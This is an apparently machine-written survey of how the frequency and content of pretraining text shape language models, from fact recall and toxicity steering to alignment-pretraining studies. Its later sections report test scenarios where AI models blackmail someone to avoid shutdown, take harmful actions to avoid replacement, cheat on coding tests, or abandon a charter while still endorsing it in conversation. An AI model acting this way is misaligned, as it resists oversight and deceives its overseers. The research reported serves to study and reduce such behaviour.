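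Developers continue to train a model after pretraining, so pronoun counts alone don't determine how the finished model will describe people. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia (2026) asked versions of OLMo 3 from several stages of this later training to write stories about people with given occupations. When the models had to assume a gender, they chose women at a higher rate than women's share of US employment in those occupations, except in heavily male-dominated ones. Gadhia didn't compare the stories with the training text, so the result doesn't show where the skew came from.

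### Separating a verb's count from its rival's

*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) examines how BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, chooses between singular and plural verbs. In "The section [add/adds] nothing", for instance, it should choose "adds". The choice could depend on how often a verb form appears or on how common it is relative to the other form. These tend to rise together in ordinary text, so observational data can't easily show which of the two matters.

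To separate them, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs from Wikipedia, put back a chosen number for each verb, and trained BERT from scratch. In one set of models, each verb's singular and plural forms appeared equally often, from once to 10,000 times each, and the error rate fell steadily as the count rose. In another set, they fixed the count of one form at 100 or 1,000 and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. The more common the other form was, the more mistakes the model made on the fixed one.

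A classifier trained on the model's vectors helped explain these errors. It often failed to identify whether a rare verb's form was singular or plural, and this accounted for most of the mistakes that came from low counts. But the classifier did no worse when the competing form was more common. In those cases, the model's vector still contained the right information, but the model produced the more common form, much as GPT-4 tended to produce probable words when it decoded ciphers.

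BERT had nevertheless learned something close to a general rule for subject-verb agreement. In nonsense sentences, its error rate was 15.6% when the subject and verb had appeared together in training and 17.6% when they never had. It needed somewhere between 10 and 100 examples of a verb to learn whether a form was singular or plural.

This is stronger evidence about frequency than the document replacements provide, because the researchers set the counts directly and changed less than 1% of the training text. It is harder to control how often a fact appears, because writers can state the same fact in many ways.

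### What co-occurrence counts miss

Many of the documents that Nadkarni and colleagues replaced didn't state the fact being tested. GPT-5 judged that 9.8% to 61.3% of the documents it read contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the search method, and that 39.8% to 91.8% were at least on the right topic. Its judgments agreed only moderately with a human annotator's. For the search methods, it read only the 20 best matches for each question, while the experiments replaced 1,000, so the share of replaced documents that contained the answer was probably lower.

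A model can also learn a fact from text that these searches miss. Oji and colleagues found that text in another language can help. They removed every Persian sentence about the subjects of their questions from the training data. In Persian, the model still answered 39.9% of the questions it could answer in English, but only 24.4% of those it couldn't. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text hardly transferred to Persian.

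Some text teaches a fact without making the correct pair of names appear together more often than the incorrect pairs. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts, written either as plain statements, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton," or as short passages that refer to the answer indirectly. One such passage might give a colour to each of three cities and then say that the capital of Andoria is green. Andoria appears with all three cities equally often, so co-occurrence within the passage can't identify the capital.

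A Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights answered simple questions perfectly after training on either plain statements or indirect passages. When a question required two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, it was right 38.8% of the time after plain statements and 92.5% after indirect passages. After plain statements, it also gave "Copperton" nearly the same probability whether the sentence stated that the capital was or was *not* Copperton. The indirect passages may have helped partly because they gave the model practice in combining statements, and the experiment used fine-tuning on a few dozen facts, not pretraining. Still, it shows that plain co-occurrence can produce correct answers without teaching a model to use the fact in other ways.

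Another problem is that replacing documents changes other frequencies too. In the test with 367 facts, the documents with both names made up 4.7% of all documents but 8.5% of the tokens, so they were longer than average and probably mentioned many other people and places. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) avoided retraining by estimating causal effects from observational data, and concluded that co-occurrence influences models' answers. But the accuracy of such estimates depends on their assumptions about what else affects the answers.

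### Why identical runs differ

Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the differences between their identical runs to the way training is split across many processors. The original models got every newly learned question right because the researchers chose the questions on that basis. When they repeated the same training on the same text, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was only 78% to 90%. On questions that the original models had not yet learned, accuracy should have been zero, but the repeated runs scored 12% to 21%. Many of these questions were evidently borderline, so comparing an altered run with the original model would exaggerate the effect of the documents. The researchers therefore compared altered runs with repeated runs.

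In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) removed this source of noise by making training exactly repeatable. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models, each on 2.5 billion tokens. For 24 of them, they changed one sequence in the batch at step 200 of 9,536, inserting either a 194-token passage of ordinary prose or random characters. Until that step, each altered model was identical to an unaltered twin.

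By the end of training, the distance between an altered model's weights and its twin's was 44% of the usual distance between two models with different random starts. This distance was almost the same whether the inserted text was prose or random characters. The altered model and its twin still had nearly the same overall loss. A small early change seems to send training along a somewhat different path, regardless of the text's content. If replacing a document changes the answer to one question, that alone is weak evidence that the model learned the answer from that document. Averages over many questions and several runs are more reliable.

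### From a short stretch to a full training run

For the larger OLMo 2 model, each altered stretch was 150 of about 930,000 steps, and the later one ended only 0.3% of the way through pretraining. These experiments can show that certain documents helped the model learn certain facts at that point, but not that the finished model would lack those facts without the documents, because later text will mention most of the facts again. The experiments also mainly test facts that a model learns very early. Those are probably common facts, so results may differ for rare ones.

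An effect that appears right after the change may also fade. Speck and Shepard found that a model that had processed a prose passage once was measurably better at predicting it 50 steps later, for both passages and all eight random starts. By the end of training, they could no longer detect the difference. Biderman and colleagues swapped pronouns in the last part of training, so their experiment doesn't show whether further training on ordinary text would have weakened the effect.

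The effect of frequency can also change during training. Biderman and colleagues repeated Razeghi and colleagues' multiplication test on Pythia checkpoints, with four solved examples in the prompt. In the model with 12 billion weights, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers was 13 points at step 13,000, 47 points at step 65,000 and 76 points at the end of training. In the model with 1 billion weights, it never exceeded 13 points. The researchers describe a sudden change after step 65,000 in the larger models, but the rise looks more gradual from these figures.

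An experiment early in training could therefore understate how much frequency matters later. It could also overstate the later effect, since Wu and colleagues found that their transformers relied most on co-occurrence early in training.

Continuing an experiment until the end of training avoids some of these problems. One experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* added texts about invented subjects throughout a run of 100,000 steps. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often they would appear next. The finished model answered 25% of the questions about them correctly. This is direct evidence about what a model retains, but the program chose the frequencies in response to the model's progress. If it raised the frequency of facts the model was slow to learn, the most frequent facts could also be the ones the model had learned least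 well.

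## Toxic text and writing about AI: how their share affects a model's conduct

Pretraining text can also affect how a model tends to behave, such as whether it insults people or chooses deception to reach a goal. For example, swapping pronouns in a small part of the text made models less likely to follow gender stereotypes. Removing bad text before training is an obvious way to improve a model's conduct, and developers still do it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and sensitive personal information.

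However, a model trained on little abusive text may be worse at recognising abuse. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered text wrote toxic text least often but were the worst at identifying it.

### A cleaner direction for toxicity

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed that a model represents a concept poorly if the concept is rare in its training text. Their argument starts from superposition, the overlap between the directions of different concepts, or features, that may also cause errors in factual recall. Pushing the model's vectors away from toxicity would then also disturb any concept whose direction overlaps with it. They measure a feature's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other feature:

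entanglement of feature *i* = largest value of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| over all other features *j*

Each *v* is a vector of length 1, so the overlap is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for parallel ones. One feature can be less entangled at the expense of others. For example, three features in a plane overlap least when the lines along their directions are 60 degrees apart, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are only 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the third feature's entanglement drops to 0.17, but the other two have 0.94.

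To test whether frequency affects this arrangement, the researchers trained a tiny transformer with four dimensions on sequences from three rules, each of which cycles through the same four symbols differently. The rules produce 12 distinct sequences, which the researchers treated as features. They made one rule's sequences rarer and trained the model ten times on each mixture. The rare features were more entangled than the rest, and their entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8 as they became more common.

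The researchers then trained OLMo models with 1 billion weights on about 20 billion tokens of C4, which contains little toxic text. They added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content, varying their share of the training data from 0% to 25%. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so any change had to come from the added posts. As the share of 4chan posts rose, the models became steadily better at detecting toxic text, but their general knowledge hardly changed, with scores between 31.2% and 32.8% on a multiple-choice test.

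To look for a direction, they trained a linear classifier on each attention head's output to separate toxic from harmless text. The average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan posts than in the model trained on none. The model trained on 4chan posts also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which matters more for the next step.

The classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence than the toy experiment because it doesn't measure how much the toxicity direction overlaps with other concepts. The comparison also uses only the two extreme mixtures. It does show that toxicity became easier to read from the model's vectors. Merullo and colleagues similarly found better linear maps for relations whose terms often appear together.

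### Reducing toxicity after pretraining

Li and colleagues used these classifiers to steer the models. As a model generated text, they shifted the output of the 30 heads with the most accurate classifiers away from toxicity. The table compares the model trained without 4chan posts with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts. An automated tool scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text measures how much steering harmed the model overall.

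| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the model trained without them. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the other model with strong steering, and its loss was much lower. But strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the other model. The larger increase is surprising if the 4chan model's toxicity direction overlaps less with other concepts, though the same steering setting may have moved its vectors further.

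The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts. There, medium steering of the 4chan model gave a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, while strong steering of the other model gave 13.3 at a loss of 2.88, so the 4chan posts brought no clear benefit at that level of loss.

Of the shares tested, 10% worked best for steering. Steered models trained with larger shares were more toxic, but still less toxic than the steered model trained without 4chan posts. The best share also depended on the method. After preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, toxicity on the first set of prompts was lowest with 15% 4chan posts, at 26.9, compared with 38.9 with none and 29.3 with 20%. With ordinary fine-tuning on example responses, toxicity improved by less than two points at any share. These figures come from small models and one distinctive forum, so 10% is unlikely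 to be the right share for other models or other kinds of bad text.

### Stories about good and bad AI systems

Pretraining text also contains a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on people. A model asked to act as an AI assistant might draw on this writing. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text.

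The researchers wrote 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the system's own. The second choice is misaligned, meaning it conflicts with what the developers intend. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles about AI safety, the researchers also generated thousands of documents, such as news stories and film plots, in which an AI system faces a similar choice. They generated no documents for the other questions, which came from a textbook.

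One model was trained on the ordinary text, and another on the same text with most of the writing about AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus generated documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before further tuning.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
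| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing writing about AI. The aligned documents often describe an AI system that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, so they still contain a lot of text about bad conduct. The model trained on filtered text had few examples of an AI system facing such a choice.

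Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training on example conversations and pairs of better and worse responses. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the model trained on ordinary text chose it 34% of the time. The model with misaligned documents had been slightly worse than the ordinary one before, but now did better. This resembles the result for toxic text, where bad examples made the model easier to correct later.

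The effect came with an average drop of two to four percentage points across seven tests of general ability. Each model was trained only once because a run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so part of any small difference could be due to chance.

### Stated choices and actions

A model that ignored the content of the options would score 50%, because the options came in both orders, as in the country comparisons. The scores of 45% and 51% are both close to that, so 45% doesn't necessarily mean that the ordinary model tended towards misconduct. The scores of 9% and 6% are far below 50%, so the aligned documents clearly taught the model to tell the two kinds of option apart and to pick the aligned one. These scores don't show whether the model would also act that way, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for tests that involve long tasks and tool use.

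OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used a larger model, similar to its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, another on the same amount of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, with no safety training.

On the two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In most tests of open conversation, the aligned and misaligned documents had similar effects, and models trained on either kind did as well as or better than the third copy. In agent tests, such as coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating, all three had about the same average score.

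OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make the subject more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good conduct later. The third copy skipped this stage, so the benefit could also come from the extra text. The comparison between the two kinds of document doesn't have this problem, and it shows that a model's answers to two-choice questions can change while its other conduct changes little.

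In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found a more direct gap between a model's statements and its behaviour. They invented a world where an AI dispatcher assigns jobs to trading crews, and trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens that included documents about dispatchers who follow a charter whose rules never mention price. They then tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest.

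When the two crews later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with examples of choosing the cheapest crew against the charter. After this tuning, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recalled the rules and endorsed them about as often as before, so asking about its preferences would not have revealed the change.

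That result is also hard to explain by the amount of text alone, because a small number of examples of the task itself outweighed far more writing about how dispatchers behave. The opposite experiment, with documents that favour profit and 164 examples that favour the charter, produced a similar but weaker reversal. Most of these results come from a single run and a simple task, but in a second setting, with an invented programming language, models also often failed to apply rules that the tuning examples had left out.

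Documents can still affect conduct in more realistic tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models from the AI company Anthropic on stories about AI systems that behave admirably and on documents about the company's constitution, which states the values it wants its Claude models to have. They tested the models in a fictional scenario where the model works as an agent and can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Training on a large set of these documents lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good responses.

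Blackmail was also one of the few tests where aligned documents did better than misaligned ones in OpenAI's experiment. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so it is hard to say why Anthropic's documents had a broader effect. It may be because they described a whole character and its reasons, while OpenAI's described choices in particular scenarios.

### What the documents say

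Experiments that hold the amount of text roughly constant give better evidence that its meaning matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. The first model then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American positions in politics.

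They then applied the method to models working as agents that could take harmful actions to avoid being replaced. For one model with 32 billion weights, documents and tuning together lowered the misalignment rate from 68% to 5%, and neither came close to that alone. The documents seem to have affected what the model learned from the tuning examples, and that effect would be hard to predict from the number of documents.

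Kutasov and colleagues found that the content of tuning data had a similar effect. Training on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant avoided an unethical action lowered misalignment only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the assistant's ethical reasons, misalignment fell to about 3%.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, kept harmful documents in the pretraining text but added comments to them. A classifier flagged documents making up 5.5% of the tokens as harmful. Another model then wrote a first-person reflection for each of these documents, and for an equal amount of harmless text, judging the text up to that point against a written set of values. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, so they added only about 0.55% to the training text.

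The researchers trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens and gave them all the same later tuning. A model trained with reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than a model trained on the same documents without them. Removing the harmful documents instead brought no such improvement, though the dilemma test again used two-choice questions. In smaller models, replacing the reflections with third-person comments or plain summaries removed nearly all of the gain on a test of whether the model followed the written values.

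The two studies that varied when the documents appeared gave conflicting results on the best time to add them. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding 500 million tokens of aligned documents in the last 1% of training had a larger effect on the untuned model than spreading ten times as many tokens over all of training. This fits the finding that models memorise passages better when the copies come late. After tuning, the misalignment rates were 15.2% with late documents and 13.2% with documents throughout. But Minder and colleagues found that adding the same reflections only near the end did not improve results on the moral dilemmas. Early reflections outperformed late ones by 19 points in their larger model and by about 4 in their smaller one.

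The difference may depend on how closely the test resembles the documents. The questions in the first study resembled the added stories, so having seen the stories recently could help, whereas the moral dilemmas covered situations that the reflections never targeted. Resisting prompts designed to get around a model's refusals is closer to what safety training covers, and late reflections improved this at least as much as early ones.

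### Removing a hazardous subject

Removing text works better for factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models that knew little about a hazardous area of biology but were otherwise normal. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents, and they replaced these with other text. They then compared models with 6.9 billion weights trained on the filtered and the original text.

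The researchers first had to fix the multiple-choice test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing scores 25%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second test that measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without seeing the alternatives. On the second test, the filtered models scored close to chance. These models did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense, and learned the missing subject only slowly when the researchers trained them further on about 300 million tokens of related text.

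This is roughly what we would expect from the work on factual recall. By contrast, tuning that only teaches a model to withhold a fact leaves the fact in its weights. But the researchers don't know how many mentions remained after the removal, only how much they removed, so the experiment tests a frequency that is near zero but unmeasured.

Filtering has limits even when the goal is to remove knowledge. A filtered model can still use information given in a prompt, and further training can restore part of the missing knowledge. Filtering also removes some harmless text. The experiment measured fairly small models' answers to test questions, so its results are only a rough guide to what a more capable model could do.

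Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering at different model sizes, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They either stopped the model from learning to predict individual medical tokens or hid those tokens altogether. For a model with 1.8 billion weights, hiding the tokens raised the loss on medical text to the level that a model trained on unfiltered data would reach with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents raised the loss only to the level reached with about 1/30 of the computing power.

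Both methods had a larger effect in larger models, when each filtered model was compared with an unfiltered one trained with the same computing power. The filtered models' loss on medical text still fell as they grew, only more slowly, so the larger effect doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less than smaller ones. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that larger models can learn rarer facts, which would make the few documents a filter misses more important. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear whether larger models need stricter filters.

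### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because few documents contain it. A model needs no such knowledge to produce toxic language, since it can put together an insult from ordinary words. The researchers also tested models that another group had trained with harmful text filtered out, and found them not consistently better at resisting attempts to undo their safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes filtering as more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

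Models may also need to recognise bad text only when they are being trained to avoid a tendency, such as toxicity. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with medical text filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, whereas the work on toxicity would suggest that filtering makes this training harder.

Removing writing about AI lowered the rate of misaligned answers in the study by Tice and colleagues, but by less than adding good examples did. Bad text can also do harm that appears only after later training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in an artificial pretraining set, then tuned the models to misbehave in one narrow area. On the hardest task, the rate of misbehaviour in other areas rose from about 7% to 15% as the share rose from 32.5%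 to 100%. On the easiest task, the share made little difference. These results are compatible with the finding that a 10% share of toxic text worked best, since even 32.5% is far above that.
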